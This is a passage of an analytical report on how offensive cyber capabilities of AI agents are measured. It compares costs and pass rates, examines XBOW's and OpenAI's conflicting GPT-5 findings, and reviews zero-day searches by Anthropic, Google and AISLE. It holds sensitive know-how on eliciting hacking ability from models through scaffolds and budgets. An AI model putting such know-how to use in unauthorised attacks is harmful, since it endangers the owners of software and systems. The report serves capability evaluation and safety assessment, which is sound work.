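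The true cost could differ severalfold, because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens, $1.25 per million new input tokens, and $0.125 per million input tokens it had recently processed. An agent that rereads a long history and writes little therefore costs much less per token than one that writes long scripts.

Dollar limits can be inexact because they depend on the price used to enforce them. Dhakal and colleagues used a placeholder price to decide when to stop the GPT-5.2 runs and later recalculated the costs at the official price, so the agent didn't work under exactly the dollar limit they had set.

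| Set-up | Average cost of one attempt (calculated) | Cost per success (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5, web tasks | $0.27 | $0.40 per task solved |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, web tasks | $0.67 | $0.72 per task solved |
| MAPTA with GPT-5, web tasks | $0.21 | $0.27 per task solved |
| RoboDuck, competition | $600 per challenge | $940 per flaw found |
| BugBuster, competition | $750 per challenge | $970 per flaw found |
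| Atlantis, competition | $1,950 per challenge | $2,400 per flaw found |

The competition systems had far larger budgets. Atlantis's model calls alone averaged $555 per challenge, about 160 times the estimated price of AISI's token limit. Carney reports 1.9 million model queries in total, an average of about 5,100 per team per challenge, while Reflection stopped its agent after 1,000 commands. But a challenge could involve finding and patching several flaws in millions of lines of code, so it was a much larger task than a CTF.

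This makes it impossible to tell from the final whether the systems used their models well or just used them a lot. To find out, someone would have to give a plain agent $555 of model calls for one of the same challenges. The agents in *CyberGym-E2E* also had to find and repair flaws in large programs, but they got $10.

On the web tasks, the engineered systems look cheaper than the plain agent. MAPTA cost about a third less than Codex per solved task. PentestGPT V2 also appears cheaper than Codex, but Dhakal and colleagues had to compare its median cost per task with Codex's average. This comparison favours PentestGPT V2, because a few very expensive failures raise an average but barely affect a median.

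### Why failed attempts dominate the bill

An agent stops when it finds the flag, but one that doesn't find it may continue until its budget runs out. With GPT-5, Codex's successful attempts cost $0.150 on average and its failed ones $0.505. A third of the attempts failed, and these failures accounted for about 62% of the spending. With GPT-5.5, successful attempts averaged $0.435 and failed ones $3.474. Only 16 of the 208 attempts failed, but they accounted for about 40% of the spending.

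If each attempt succeeds with probability p, there are on average (1 − p)/p failures for every success. With c_s as the cost of a successful attempt and c_f as the cost of a failed one, the cost per success is

c_s + c_f × (1 − p)/p.

For Codex with GPT-5, this gives 0.150 + 0.505 × 0.327/0.673, or about $0.40. If the tasks were harder and only 10% of attempts succeeded, with the same average costs for successes and failures, each success would cost about $4.70. At 1% it would cost about $50, almost all of it spent on failed attempts.

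A low cost per success can also mean an agent gives up early. OpenCode, another plain agent that Dhakal and colleagues ran with GPT-5, cost about $0.21 per solved task, roughly half as much as Codex. But it solved 14 or 15 fewer tasks per run, and the extra tasks Codex solved cost about $1.09 each. Someone scanning thousands of websites for any weakness might prefer OpenCode, while someone with a single target would do better with Codex.

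The choice of targets affects the cost per flaw just as much. The competition's organisers put 63 flaws into 48 challenges, so a system had a good chance of finding something wherever it looked, which is not necessarily true of ordinary software. If someone ran Atlantis on 100 programs at its average cost of $1,950 and found one flaw in each of ten, every flaw would cost $19,500, even though the system was just as good as before. A company's reported cost per finding therefore means little unless the company also reports how many targets it tried and how it chose them.

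### What a larger limit buys

Dhakal and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's solved tasks by cost, which shows roughly how success grows with the budget. The model solved 89 of the 104 tasks for $0.75 or less each, and 93 for $1.50 or less. With the full $5 limit, it solved 96 in each of two runs and 99 across both. Doubling the budget from $0.75 added four tasks, and raising it from $1.50 to $5 added between three and six, depending on whether the counts of 89 and 93 cover one run or both.

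These gains are small partly because few tasks were left to solve. Dhakal and colleagues also applied the lower limits only after the runs had ended, so their results may overstate or understate the effect of limits enforced during the runs.

A large budget can help more on harder tasks. In the joint project by AISI and Irregular, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At $1.35 per million tokens, an attempt that uses all the extra tokens costs another $54. Suppose 40% of the tasks were still unsolved at 10 million tokens. The additional successes would then cost up to $270 each, mostly because of the money spent on tasks that remained unsolved at the higher limit.

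That is a lot more than the first successes cost, but it isn't much for a government institute or a serious attacker. Running all 95 of AISI's narrow tasks once with 50 million tokens each would cost at most about $6,400 at the same rate. AISI could do this alongside the capped test it uses for trends.

More tokens help only if the model uses them to try something new. Seah and colleagues saw almost no benefit from doubling the token limit, because their model kept repeating itself. Engineering might reduce this repetition. For example, PentestGPT V2 has a rule for dropping attacks that keep failing, which could free tokens for other attacks. The system's advantage over a plain agent might then grow with the budget.

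Testing this requires measuring both systems' success rates at several budgets, using the same model and tasks. If the plain agent levelled off at $5 and the engineered system kept improving up to $50, a comparison at $0.75 would miss most of the headroom.

### Why ten attempts are worth less than the formula suggests

A tester can also spend a larger budget on several fresh attempts instead of one long one. Suppose an agent solves 30% of its tasks on the first attempt. If every task has the same 30% chance and the attempts are independent, the share solved at least once in five attempts is

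1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 1 − 0.168 = 83%.

Now suppose that the agent has a 60% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. It still averages 30% on one attempt. After five attempts, it has solved almost all of the easier half, but its total is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5), or 49%, and more attempts cannot raise that above 50%. The two agents therefore gain very different amounts from repeated attempts, even though they have the same pass@1.

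Codex's results with GPT-5 are closer to the second case. It solved 70 of the 104 tasks in each of two runs. If every task had the same chance of being solved, we would expect the two runs to solve about 93 different tasks, with about 47 solved twice. Instead, they solved 81 different tasks, with 59 solved twice. The correlation between the two runs is about 0.5, where 0 means the runs are independent and 1 means the second always repeats the first.

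The attempts at any one task may still be independent. The correlation arises because tasks differ in difficulty, so a failure on the first attempt is evidence that the task is hard. An agent with no good way to operate a browser will probably still fail on the tenth attempt at a task that needs one. If a task depends on a broken application, every attempt will fail until someone repairs it.

If Codex had the same chance of solving every task, it would solve nearly all 104 in ten attempts. If its chances instead vary between tasks according to a beta distribution fitted to the two observed runs, it would solve about 87% in five attempts and 92% in ten. Two runs are very little data for this prediction. But ten runs with GPT-5 would cost about $277, while GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% for about $70 a run. On these tasks, money was probably better spent on a stronger model than on more attempts.

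Pass@k also assumes someone can tell which attempt succeeded. This is a problem for patches because the automatic tests let many wrong ones through. One correct patch among ten is much less useful if a person has to review all ten to find it.

When a system searches a program for unknown flaws, repeated attempts may also keep finding the same easy one. Lacrosse's 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw are an extreme example. Several engineered systems try to prevent this by varying their attempts, as FuzzingBrain does with its 23 strategies.

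A system whose attempts fail for different reasons can solve more tasks with the same model and number of attempts, which would count as headroom. But some of this variety is easy to reproduce. A tester could give a plain agent 23 different sets of instructions, one for each attempt, and compare it with FuzzingBrain at equal cost.

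## Company claims: XBOW's before-and-after comparisons

XBOW hasn't published its commercial system, so outsiders can't run it against a plain agent at equal cost. They rely largely on the company's own results, which include the best-known claim that a developer's tests missed much of a model's hacking ability. In August 2025, OpenAI found GPT-5 about as good at hacking as an earlier model, o3. About a week later, XBOW announced that GPT-5 had doubled its system's performance.

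### What OpenAI found

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested the model on more than 100 public CTFs and five cyber ranges. The model worked on a Linux machine with standard hacking tools and a simple program for running commands. OpenAI ran each CTF 16 times and each range 30 times, and its main measure was pass@12, the share of tasks solved at least once in 12 attempts.

GPT-5 did no better than earlier models on the CTFs and never finished a range without hints. With a rough plan to follow, it occasionally finished two of the four easier ranges, slightly more often than o3. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 was below its threshold for high cyber risk, but warned that the results were probably lower bounds because more scaffolding or better elicitation could raise the scores substantially.

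One result suggests that the set-up held GPT-5 back. A smaller version, GPT-5 mini, finished one range twice in 30 attempts without hints. With hints, it became the first model to finish the hardest range. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger model usually ended its runs sooner. A scaffold that kept the larger model working might have raised its score.

Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, also tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and did find an improvement over o3. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. o3 had failed several of the challenges that GPT-5 solved. Irregular describes moments when GPT-5 identified the right approach but didn't pursue it, sometimes because it had assessed the approach as unlikely to work. An engineered system that gives every promising lead to an agent could plausibly turn some of these failures into successes.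 Still, Irregular judged that GPT-5 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

Irregular's results are in the same system card as OpenAI's, but de Moor and Ziegler don't mention them in their announcement for XBOW. Leaving them out makes the contrast between the two companies' findings look sharper than it was.

### What XBOW found

De Moor and Ziegler replaced the models inside XBOW's system. The old setup used a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, the best combination the company had found until then.

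| Measure, all inside XBOW's system | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal benchmark, share passed | 55% | 79% |
| Live targets hacked in the same time | Baseline | Nearly twice as many |
| Median iterations to build an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives for file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |
| Share of the other set-up's flaws found in one run | 23% | 70% |

Only the count of live targets nearly doubled. The benchmark score rose by a factor of 1.4, although the failure rate fell by more than half, from 45% to 21%. The live run was much shorter than a full penetration test, so it favoured whichever model found its first flaws quickly.

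The last row is hard to interpret. If both percentages compare the same two lists of flaws, the shared flaws make up 70% of the old list and 23% of the new one. The new list would then be about three times as long, which is a bigger difference than XBOW claims anywhere else. The lists may instead have come from several runs. De Moor and Ziegler also don't report how many of its earlier findings each set-up repeats in a single run. A system that finds every flaw half the time would rediscover only half of its own list, so the old set-up may be able to find some of the flaws it missed when it scored 23%.

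The number of iterations is a poor measure of effort because GPT-5 wrote unusually long scripts and so did more in each iteration. XBOW later had the opposite problem with Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which took smaller steps. According to Ziegler's *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (2026), Opus 4.7 at first looked weaker than Opus 4.6 because XBOW allowed both models the same number of responses. When Ziegler compared them at equal token budgets, Opus 4.7 did better.

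XBOW's own test had therefore underestimated a model, much as the company believed OpenAI's tests had underestimated GPT-5. If XBOW also limited the number of responses in its 2025 benchmark, GPT-5 would have had an advantage because it wrote long scripts.

### A new model in the same system

XBOW measured the effect of changing the model. With X for XBOW's system, the result on its internal benchmark is

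P(X, GPT-5) − P(X, Sonnet and Gemini) = 79% − 55% = 24 points.

To measure headroom, XBOW would have had to change the system instead. With O for OpenAI's harness, the headroom would be

P(X, GPT-5) − P(O, GPT-5).

Neither XBOW nor OpenAI has published a score for GPT-5 on XBOW's tasks in OpenAI's harness. The headroom would be 4 points if that score were 75% and 39 points if it were 40%, and XBOW's figures are compatible with both.

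XBOW's result could still mean that OpenAI missed a real improvement between models. But OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, while XBOW compared it with Sonnet and Gemini. De Moor and Ziegler say only that they "didn't get much joy out of o3". Sonnet and Gemini were XBOW's best option at the time, so o3 presumably scored below 55%, and GPT-5 would have beaten it by more than 24 points. Part of that lead could come from o3 fitting poorly with XBOW's system. De Moor and Ziegler report that early reasoning models did worse there because they planned at length when they should have been exploring.

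The tasks were different too. OpenAI's CTFs included cryptography, reverse engineering and attacks on compiled programs, while XBOW's system attacks websites. GPT-5 could have been much better than o3 at web hacking and about the same at everything else.

OpenAI's scoring rule could also have hidden an improvement. If one model solves a task in 20% of attempts and a better model solves it in 40%, their pass@12 scores would be 93% and 99.8%, so doubling the success rate adds only 7 points. De Moor and Ziegler say GPT-5 found flaws more consistently, and pass@12 mostly hides that kind of progress. Irregular measured average success rates and saw an improvement. OpenAI could have fixed this by also reporting pass@1, without building a better system. The scoring rule can't explain the results on the ranges, though, because GPT-5 failed all 30 unaided attempts at each one.

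To find out whether OpenAI's harness hid an improvement, someone would have to run both models in both systems on the same tasks and calculate

[P(X, GPT-5) − P(X, o3)] − [P(O, GPT-5) − P(O, o3)].

A clearly positive result over several runs with equal token budgets would support XBOW's claim. Including a plain agent such as Codex in the comparison would show whether a good general scaffold was enough to reveal the improvement. XBOW's system would also need to attempt OpenAI's cyber ranges, because success on websites doesn't show that the system could help GPT-5 move through a network.

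GPT-5 did well in some other tests. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered it in elite CTF competitions, and it came 25th in one of the year's hardest events, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. Codex with GPT-5 also solved about two-thirds of XBOW's public web tasks. These results make it more likely that GPT-5 was a capable hacker in August 2025, but its CTF placing doesn't show whether o3 would have done as well.

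Putting GPT-5 in a specialised system doesn't guarantee success, either. The blog post *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025* (2025) describes a professional web tester's trial of the model in Strix, a publicly available hacking agent. In two and a half days, Strix used nearly seven million tokens on deliberately vulnerable sites and found one flaw, after the tester had given it the exact parameter to attack. The tester calls the experiment unscientific, admits to a bias against AI and stopped runs that seemed stuck for 40 minutes. Since Codex did much better with the same model, the problem was probably Strix or the way the tester ran it.

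### XBOW's results with newer models

XBOW has continued to test new models inside its system. Ziegler (2026) reports in *GPT-5.5* that GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws in the company's benchmark, Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. Even without the source code, GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5 did with it.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 2025 results, because GPT-5 failed 21% of the benchmark in 2025 and 40% in 2026. XBOW must have changed the tasks, the limits or the scoring. Ford (2026) announced in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* that GPT-5.5 had cut missed flaws by 75% compared with GPT-5 and by 44% compared with Opus 4.6. Those percentages match the drops from 40% and 18% to 10% in Ziegler's results, so Ford appears to be restating them.

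The benchmark consists of old versions of open-source applications in which XBOW had found a real flaw. This gives every task a known answer, but it leaves out any flaw that XBOW's system has never found. A 10% miss rate therefore doesn't mean that the system would find 90% of the flaws in a customer's website. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of some of these flaws, if anyone had published them.

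In May 2026 XBOW published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026). Each model could take up to 80 actions per task, and an action could be a whole script. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both had the source code. If Opus 4.6 again missed 18%, Mythos Preview missed about 10%, roughly the same as GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was the most accurate model per output token that XBOW had tested, but at its expected price other models gave better results for the same money.

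Ziegler also found that removing the model's access to the running website hurt its performance more than removing the source code. This shows that an assessment based only on reading code could miss a lot. He presents the result as an argument for XBOW, which gives models a safe way to interact with live sites. But a plain agent with a shell and a network connection can interact with a live site too, so the experiment doesn't show that testers need XBOW's system.

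XBOW's staff used Mythos Preview in both Claude Code and their own system, so they could have compared the two systems running the same model. For Claude Code, however, Ziegler mainly describes the testers' impressions and gives no web benchmark score to compare with that of XBOW's system.

XBOW's independence is also limited. Anthropic cites these results as coming from "an independent security platform", and XBOW is a separate company, but it had early access to the model and sells a product that becomes more attractive when models improve. Still, its report wasn't simply advertising for Anthropic, because XBOW published unflattering results too, including that Mythos Preview judged the safety of commands less accurately than Opus 4.6.

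### Forty hours of work in 28 minutes

XBOW also argues that general measures of AI progress underestimate specialised systems. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026), the International AI Safety Report 2026 put the time horizon for software engineering at about 30 minutes and concluded that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks. Ziegler replies that in 2024 XBOW took 28 minutes to match an expert's 40-hour assessment.

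*XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) reports that five professionals had 40 hours to solve as many of XBOW's 104 web tasks as they could. The best of them solved 85%, the same share as XBOW's system. The 40 hours were therefore spread over many short tasks, at an average of 27 minutes per solved task, which is close to the 30-minute horizon that Ziegler considers misleading. XBOW's system took 28 minutes for all 104 tasks, which shows that software can work on many short tasks at once. That is valuable to an attacker but doesn't demonstrate a longer time horizon.

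Ziegler's better argument is about how XBOW divides up its work. Its coordinator hands out hundreds of jobs, each of which would take a person about 30 minutes. Every agent starts afresh, so one agent's mistake doesn't carry over to the others. If this works reliably, a model that can only handle half-hour jobs could complete an attack that would take a person days, and testing the model alone wouldn't show this.

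Ziegler's main example is a 48-step attack in which XBOW's system turned a minor flaw into a way to read a file from the server. This shows that such an attack is possible, but a time horizon depends on the success rate, and he doesn't report how many similar attempts failed. He also concedes that XBOW works within the agreed limits of a penetration test and doesn't carry out a full intrusion, which would include moving through a network and stealing data.

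Plain agents have also improved at long tasks. Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's longest tasks without any of XBOW's coordination. To show that specialised systems still have an advantage, XBOW would have to compare its system with a plain agent running the same model, on tasks with known human completion times.

### The HackerOne ranking

XBOW's best external evidence comes from HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws. XBOW reached first place in the US ranking in June 2025, and Waisman (2025) later announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had ranked first worldwide for the second quarter. The company then stopped pursuing the ranking and focused on its customers.

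XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* breaks down nearly 1,060 reports by outcome. The published categories add up to 1,044.

| Outcome | Reports | Share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Acknowledged but not resolved | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 | 20% |
| Informative, with no action needed | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

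Of the 886 reports with a decision, companies had accepted 433, or 49%. Counting duplicates raises this to 72%, which is a fairer measure of whether XBOW can find real flaws, because a duplicate usually means someone else found the same flaw first. Some reports marked "informative" also described real flaws that a company's rules excluded, such as flaws in another company's software. But XBOW's own figures contradict its statement that the owners had confirmed "every submission".

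The company also lists 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low-severity reports from the previous 90 days. These add up to 885, about twice the number of accepted reports, so they must include many that nobody had accepted. Some of the reports rated critical may therefore not be confirmed critical flaws.

In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins explains that researchers earn reputation points for the number and complexity of their reports, so they can rise in the rankings by finding many small flaws or a few serious ones. XBOW had found many small ones. Its score of around 17, apparently on HackerOne's 50-point impact scale, reflected mostly low- and medium-severity flaws. Prins thinks such tools are still bad at finding flaws that depend on what a business intends its software to do. HackerOne has since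 ranked companies separately from individuals, partly because people complained that individuals were competing with funded teams.

Amélie Koran, a security practitioner, similarly told CyberScoop that XBOW's findings were mostly "surface material". Casey Ellis, who founded a rival platform, said that systems like XBOW find flaws that are easy to test for and confirm automatically. De Moor disagreed and promised examples of more complex flaws. The company has since published several, including the 48-step attack, and it had already reported a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks VPN product that affected more than 2,000 machines. These examples show that XBOW can find complex flaws, but most of its findings could still be simple.

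XBOW's staff also helped to interpret each programme's rules, built software to select promising targets and reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. The company says its staff took no part in finding or exploiting the flaws. But it doesn't report how many findings the reviewers rejected, so the acceptance rate describes the system and its reviewers together. The team itself also withdrew most of the reports in the "not applicable" category. This may have protected its ranking, since GitHub warns researchers that having reports closed as "not applicable" can lower their reputation on HackerOne.

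De Moor admitted that the rewards didn't cover the cost of running the system, which suggests that a large computing budget helped XBOW reach the top. The shortfall matters less for judging the danger, because an attacker could make much more from a serious flaw than a company pays for reporting it.

The ranking provides no evidence about GPT-5, because XBOW had submitted the 1,060 reports by June 2025, before GPT-5 came out. Ziegler still cited the same total in March 2026. Nobody entered a plain agent in the same programmes with a similar budget, so the ranking can't show how much of the success came from XBOW's engineering.

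### A scale for company claims

Five questions help to judge how reliable a claim like XBOW's is:

1. Did the testers know the right answers, for example because they had planted the flaws?
2. Did someone outside the company check the results?
3. Can other people run the same tasks?
4. Does the company disclose how many tasks or targets it tried, including the failures?
5. Did a plain agent with the same model attempt the same tasks?

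A claim gets one point for each yes and half a point for each partial yes. The total measures how well outsiders can check a result, but a claim without the fifth point is not evidence of headroom, whatever its total.

APX Labs, a smaller company, is a useful comparison because it tested its system, Cipher, on XBOW's public tasks. CybersecTools' *APX Labs Cipher XBOW Validation Benchmark* reports that Cipher received only each application's web address and achieved a "detection rate" of 86.7%. APX Labs published its exploit scripts and a record of what Cipher missed, which XBOW hasn't done for its main claims. But 86.7% can't be the share of XBOW's 104 tasks that Cipher solved, because 90 tasks would be 86.5% and 91 would be 87.5%. The company may have left out some tasks, or counted flaws instead of applications.

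XBOW's system has also been in one outside comparison, which the security firm Doyensec ran for XBOW's competitor Aikido. Pedhapati, in *Hacktron vs. XBOW and Aikido*, gives the results for Fider, an open-source web application. XBOW reported 25 flaws, 24 of them real, and Aikido reported 19, 17 of them real. Neither Aikido nor Pedhapati, who works for another competitor, had a reason to flatter XBOW. The single false report contradicts Ziegler's claim of "zero false positives", though 24 out of 25 is a very good result. Nobody knows how many flaws Fider contains, so the share that XBOW missed is unknown.

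| Claim | Known answers | Outside check | Public tasks | Failures disclosed | Same model in a plain agent | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW: 55% to 79% with GPT-5 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | 1.5 |
| XBOW: nearly twice as many live targets | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| XBOW: 1,060 HackerOne reports | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | 1.5 |
| XBOW: miss rates for 2026 models | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | 1.5 |
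| XBOW: 24 real flaws in Fider | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | 2.5 |
| XBOW: 85% of its 104 tasks in 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| APX Labs: 86.7% on the same tasks | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | 2.5 |

The internal benchmarks get half a point for disclosure because XBOW gives percentages but not the number of tasks. The HackerOne reports also get half a point because XBOW lists their outcomes but not how many websites it attacked without finding anything.

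The claim about live targets, which is the main support for the word "doubling", gets no points. It could still be true, and the benchmark result points in the same direction, but outsiders have almost no way to check it. By comparison, the research system PentestGPT V2 would get four points for its lead over Codex on XBOW's public tasks, though that lead was only 3 to 5 percentage points.

XBOW could earn the fifth point without publishing its system. It would need to run Claude Code or Codex on its internal benchmark, with the same model and token budget as its own agents, and publish both scores.

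## Real flaws found in widely used software

XBOW's internal benchmark contains only flaws that its own system had already found. Searching for zero-days in widely used software tests whether a model can find flaws that nobody knew about, and that it therefore can't have memorised, in programs people depend on. Anthropic turned to this kind of test because Claude Mythos Preview could solve most of its benchmark tasks.

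Earlier discoveries can still help a model find new flaws. Stenberg, the founder of curl, reports that whenever the project announces a set of flaws, researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. Some zero-days are therefore closely related to flaws that were already public.

### What a list of confirmed flaws can establish

A confirmed zero-day shows that a particular model, in a particular system and with some amount of human help, found that flaw at least once. This sets a minimum for what the combination can do, which matters for safety because an attacker may need only one serious flaw.

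A list of discovered flaws doesn't give a success rate. A company that announces 20 flaws may have searched 20 programs or 2,000, and those programs may have contained 25 flaws or 25,000. The company could publish how many programs it searched, but nobody knows how many flaws they contained. Without a plain agent as a control, the list also doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed. The zero-days from the AI Cyber Challenge have the same limitation.

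Two searches of the same code can give a rough idea of how many flaws it contains. If one system finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If one system lists 20 flaws, the other lists 15, and 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60, so the first system found about a third of them. The method assumes the searches are independent. If both systems tend to find the easy flaws, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. Both systems must also search the same version of the program, but maintainers usually fix the first system's findings before the second one starts, so there is no overlap to count.

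### Mythos Preview in a simple scaffold

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team at Anthropic searched for zero-days. The team put a program and its source code in a sealed-off container, started Claude Code and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check.

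The team added three things to this plain agent. A model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate agents then worked through the files from highest rated to lowest, each on a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same bug. Finally, another agent read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary network connections. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

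Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library for processing video, cost about $10,000. They found several flaws, including one that had gone undetected through 16 years of fuzzing and review. It appears only when a single video frame has 65,536 sections, while real videos have a handful. A fuzzer that makes random changes to ordinary videos would almost never produce such a frame, but a model reading the code can detect that the section counter can outgrow the space reserved for it. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack, so an old flaw that fuzzers missed isn't necessarily dangerous.

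People chose the targets, wrote the prompt and checked the results, but the model found almost all of the flaws without further help. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time, and within one level 98% of the time. Anthropic estimates from this that its unreviewed findings include more than a thousand additional critical flaws. But the team sent its most severe findings to the reviewers, so these reports may not be typical of the rest. When Anthropic published the account in April 2026, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and outsiders could check very little of it.

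In one test with a known number of attempts, Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | Share of runs (calculated) | Most severe results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | About 250 to 275 | Just under 4% | One crash at level 3 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | 8.5% | Ten at level 5, full control of the program's execution |

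If Anthropic kept the scaffold the same, as its description suggests, the difference comes from the model. The percentages are success rates per run, though, and don't measure what share of the existing flaws each model found.

Finding these flaws evidently didn't require a system like Atlantis. Much of this ability is therefore not headroom, because a government institute could have seen it with a scaffold it already had, by giving the model real programs to search and a budget of several thousand dollars.

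However, the file rating and the separate agents may have helped. Anthropic's account gives no results for Mythos Preview without them, so their contribution is unknown. A tester could easily copy both.

The results also don't show that engineered systems would have failed on the same programs. We know fuzzers missed the FFmpeg flaw because people had fuzzed the library for years. To find out whether an engineered system would also fail, someone would have to run it on OpenBSD with a $20,000 budget.

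### Big Sleep and AISLE

Big Sleep is an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's security research team. It grew out of Naptime, a project that gave language models specialised tools for finding vulnerabilities. Google Project Zero (2024) announced Big Sleep's first real-world discovery, an exploitable memory flaw in the database engine SQLite, which the developers fixed the day they received the report. In August 2025 Google announced 20 more flaws in open-source software. According to *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (Çelebi, 2025), Big Sleep found and reproduced these flaws itself, and people verified them before they were reported.

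Big Sleep's best-known find is another SQLite flaw, from 2025, which attackers already knew about. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing an attack but couldn't identify the flaw. Techzine reports that Big Sleep identified it, although years of fuzzing and manual review had missed it. The flaw had a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

The analysts' information may have narrowed the search a lot. Google declined to explain how Big Sleep found the vulnerability, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, so outsiders can't tell whether a plain agent with the same information would have found it too.

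AISLE, a security company, has run an engineered system on open-source software since mid-2025. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reports more than 180 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) in over 30 projects. Fort writes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that 15 of them were in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, including all 12 flaws fixed in one security release. People outside AISLE had to accept each flaw, which makes the count hard to inflate. But without the number of searches and rejected reports, the count is only a minimum.

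Fort concludes that the system matters more than the model. AISLE uses models from several developers, and he writes that Anthropic's did not consistently outperform the others. He also considers Anthropic's scaffold very similar to what AISLE and others have built, because it chooses files, tests guesses and checks the results. AISLE sells its system, so he has a commercial reason to credit it, but Anthropic has just as strong a reason to credit the model.

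AISLE's searches of programs that Anthropic had already examined are more informative. AISLE says it found three more vulnerabilities in the FreeBSD operating system after Anthropic had finished working on it. In August 2026, AISLE announced six high-severity and critical flaws in FFmpeg, one of them 19 years old. It also filed 29 reports on curl that month, six of which became CVEs.

Anthropic's searches had therefore missed serious flaws. This doesn't prove that AISLE's system is better than a plain agent, because almost any second search may find something the first didn't. Another thousand runs of Mythos Preview might have found some of the same flaws.

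### Weaker models that see the right code

Fort tested weaker models on the flaws Anthropic had announced. He gave eight models, most of them small or cheap, only the FreeBSD function that contained a 17-year-old flaw, and all eight found it. One used only 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Of eight models, only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, identified the whole sequence of errors. Another model found part of it, and one labeled the code secure.

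These models didn't have to choose where to look. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Fort gave the models hints. He told them that the FreeBSD function handled data from the network and that a certain length value came from that data. The flaw was that the function never checked this length, so his hints nearly gave away the answer. Fort acknowledges that the test doesn't show that small models could find the flaw on their own.

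False alarms are the other difficulty. Fort gave six models both the flawed function and the repaired one, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. The test was difficult because the two versions look almost the same, but even a much lower rate of false alarms would be a problem in a large program. Suppose 5 of 10,000 functions have a flaw, and a model flags all 5 along with 10% of the others. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 200 would be right.

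*System Over Model* describes Fort's nano-analyzer, a simple scanner that searches an entire program. For each file, a small model writes a briefing, looks for flaws in the code, and then reviews its own findings in several sceptical rounds. The scanner can search the program's text but never runs the program.

Fort's two tests on the FreeBSD flaw had three models in common. The table shows how many of three runs gave the right answer.

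| Model | Single function: flaw found | Single function: repair recognised | nano-analyzer, whole file: flaw found | nano-analyzer, whole file: repair recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With nano-analyzer, the smallest model stopped reporting the repaired flaw but missed the real one once. Some of the improvement may reflect ability the model already had, since the model was the same. But the amount of code also changed, and there were only three runs. A run on the repaired file also counted as correct even if the scanner raised false alarms about other parts of the file.

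Fort then used nano-analyzer with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model in that series, to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. With help from coding assistants, he and his colleagues examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, in the same part of the kernel as the flaw Anthropic had found. The security team was still investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old.

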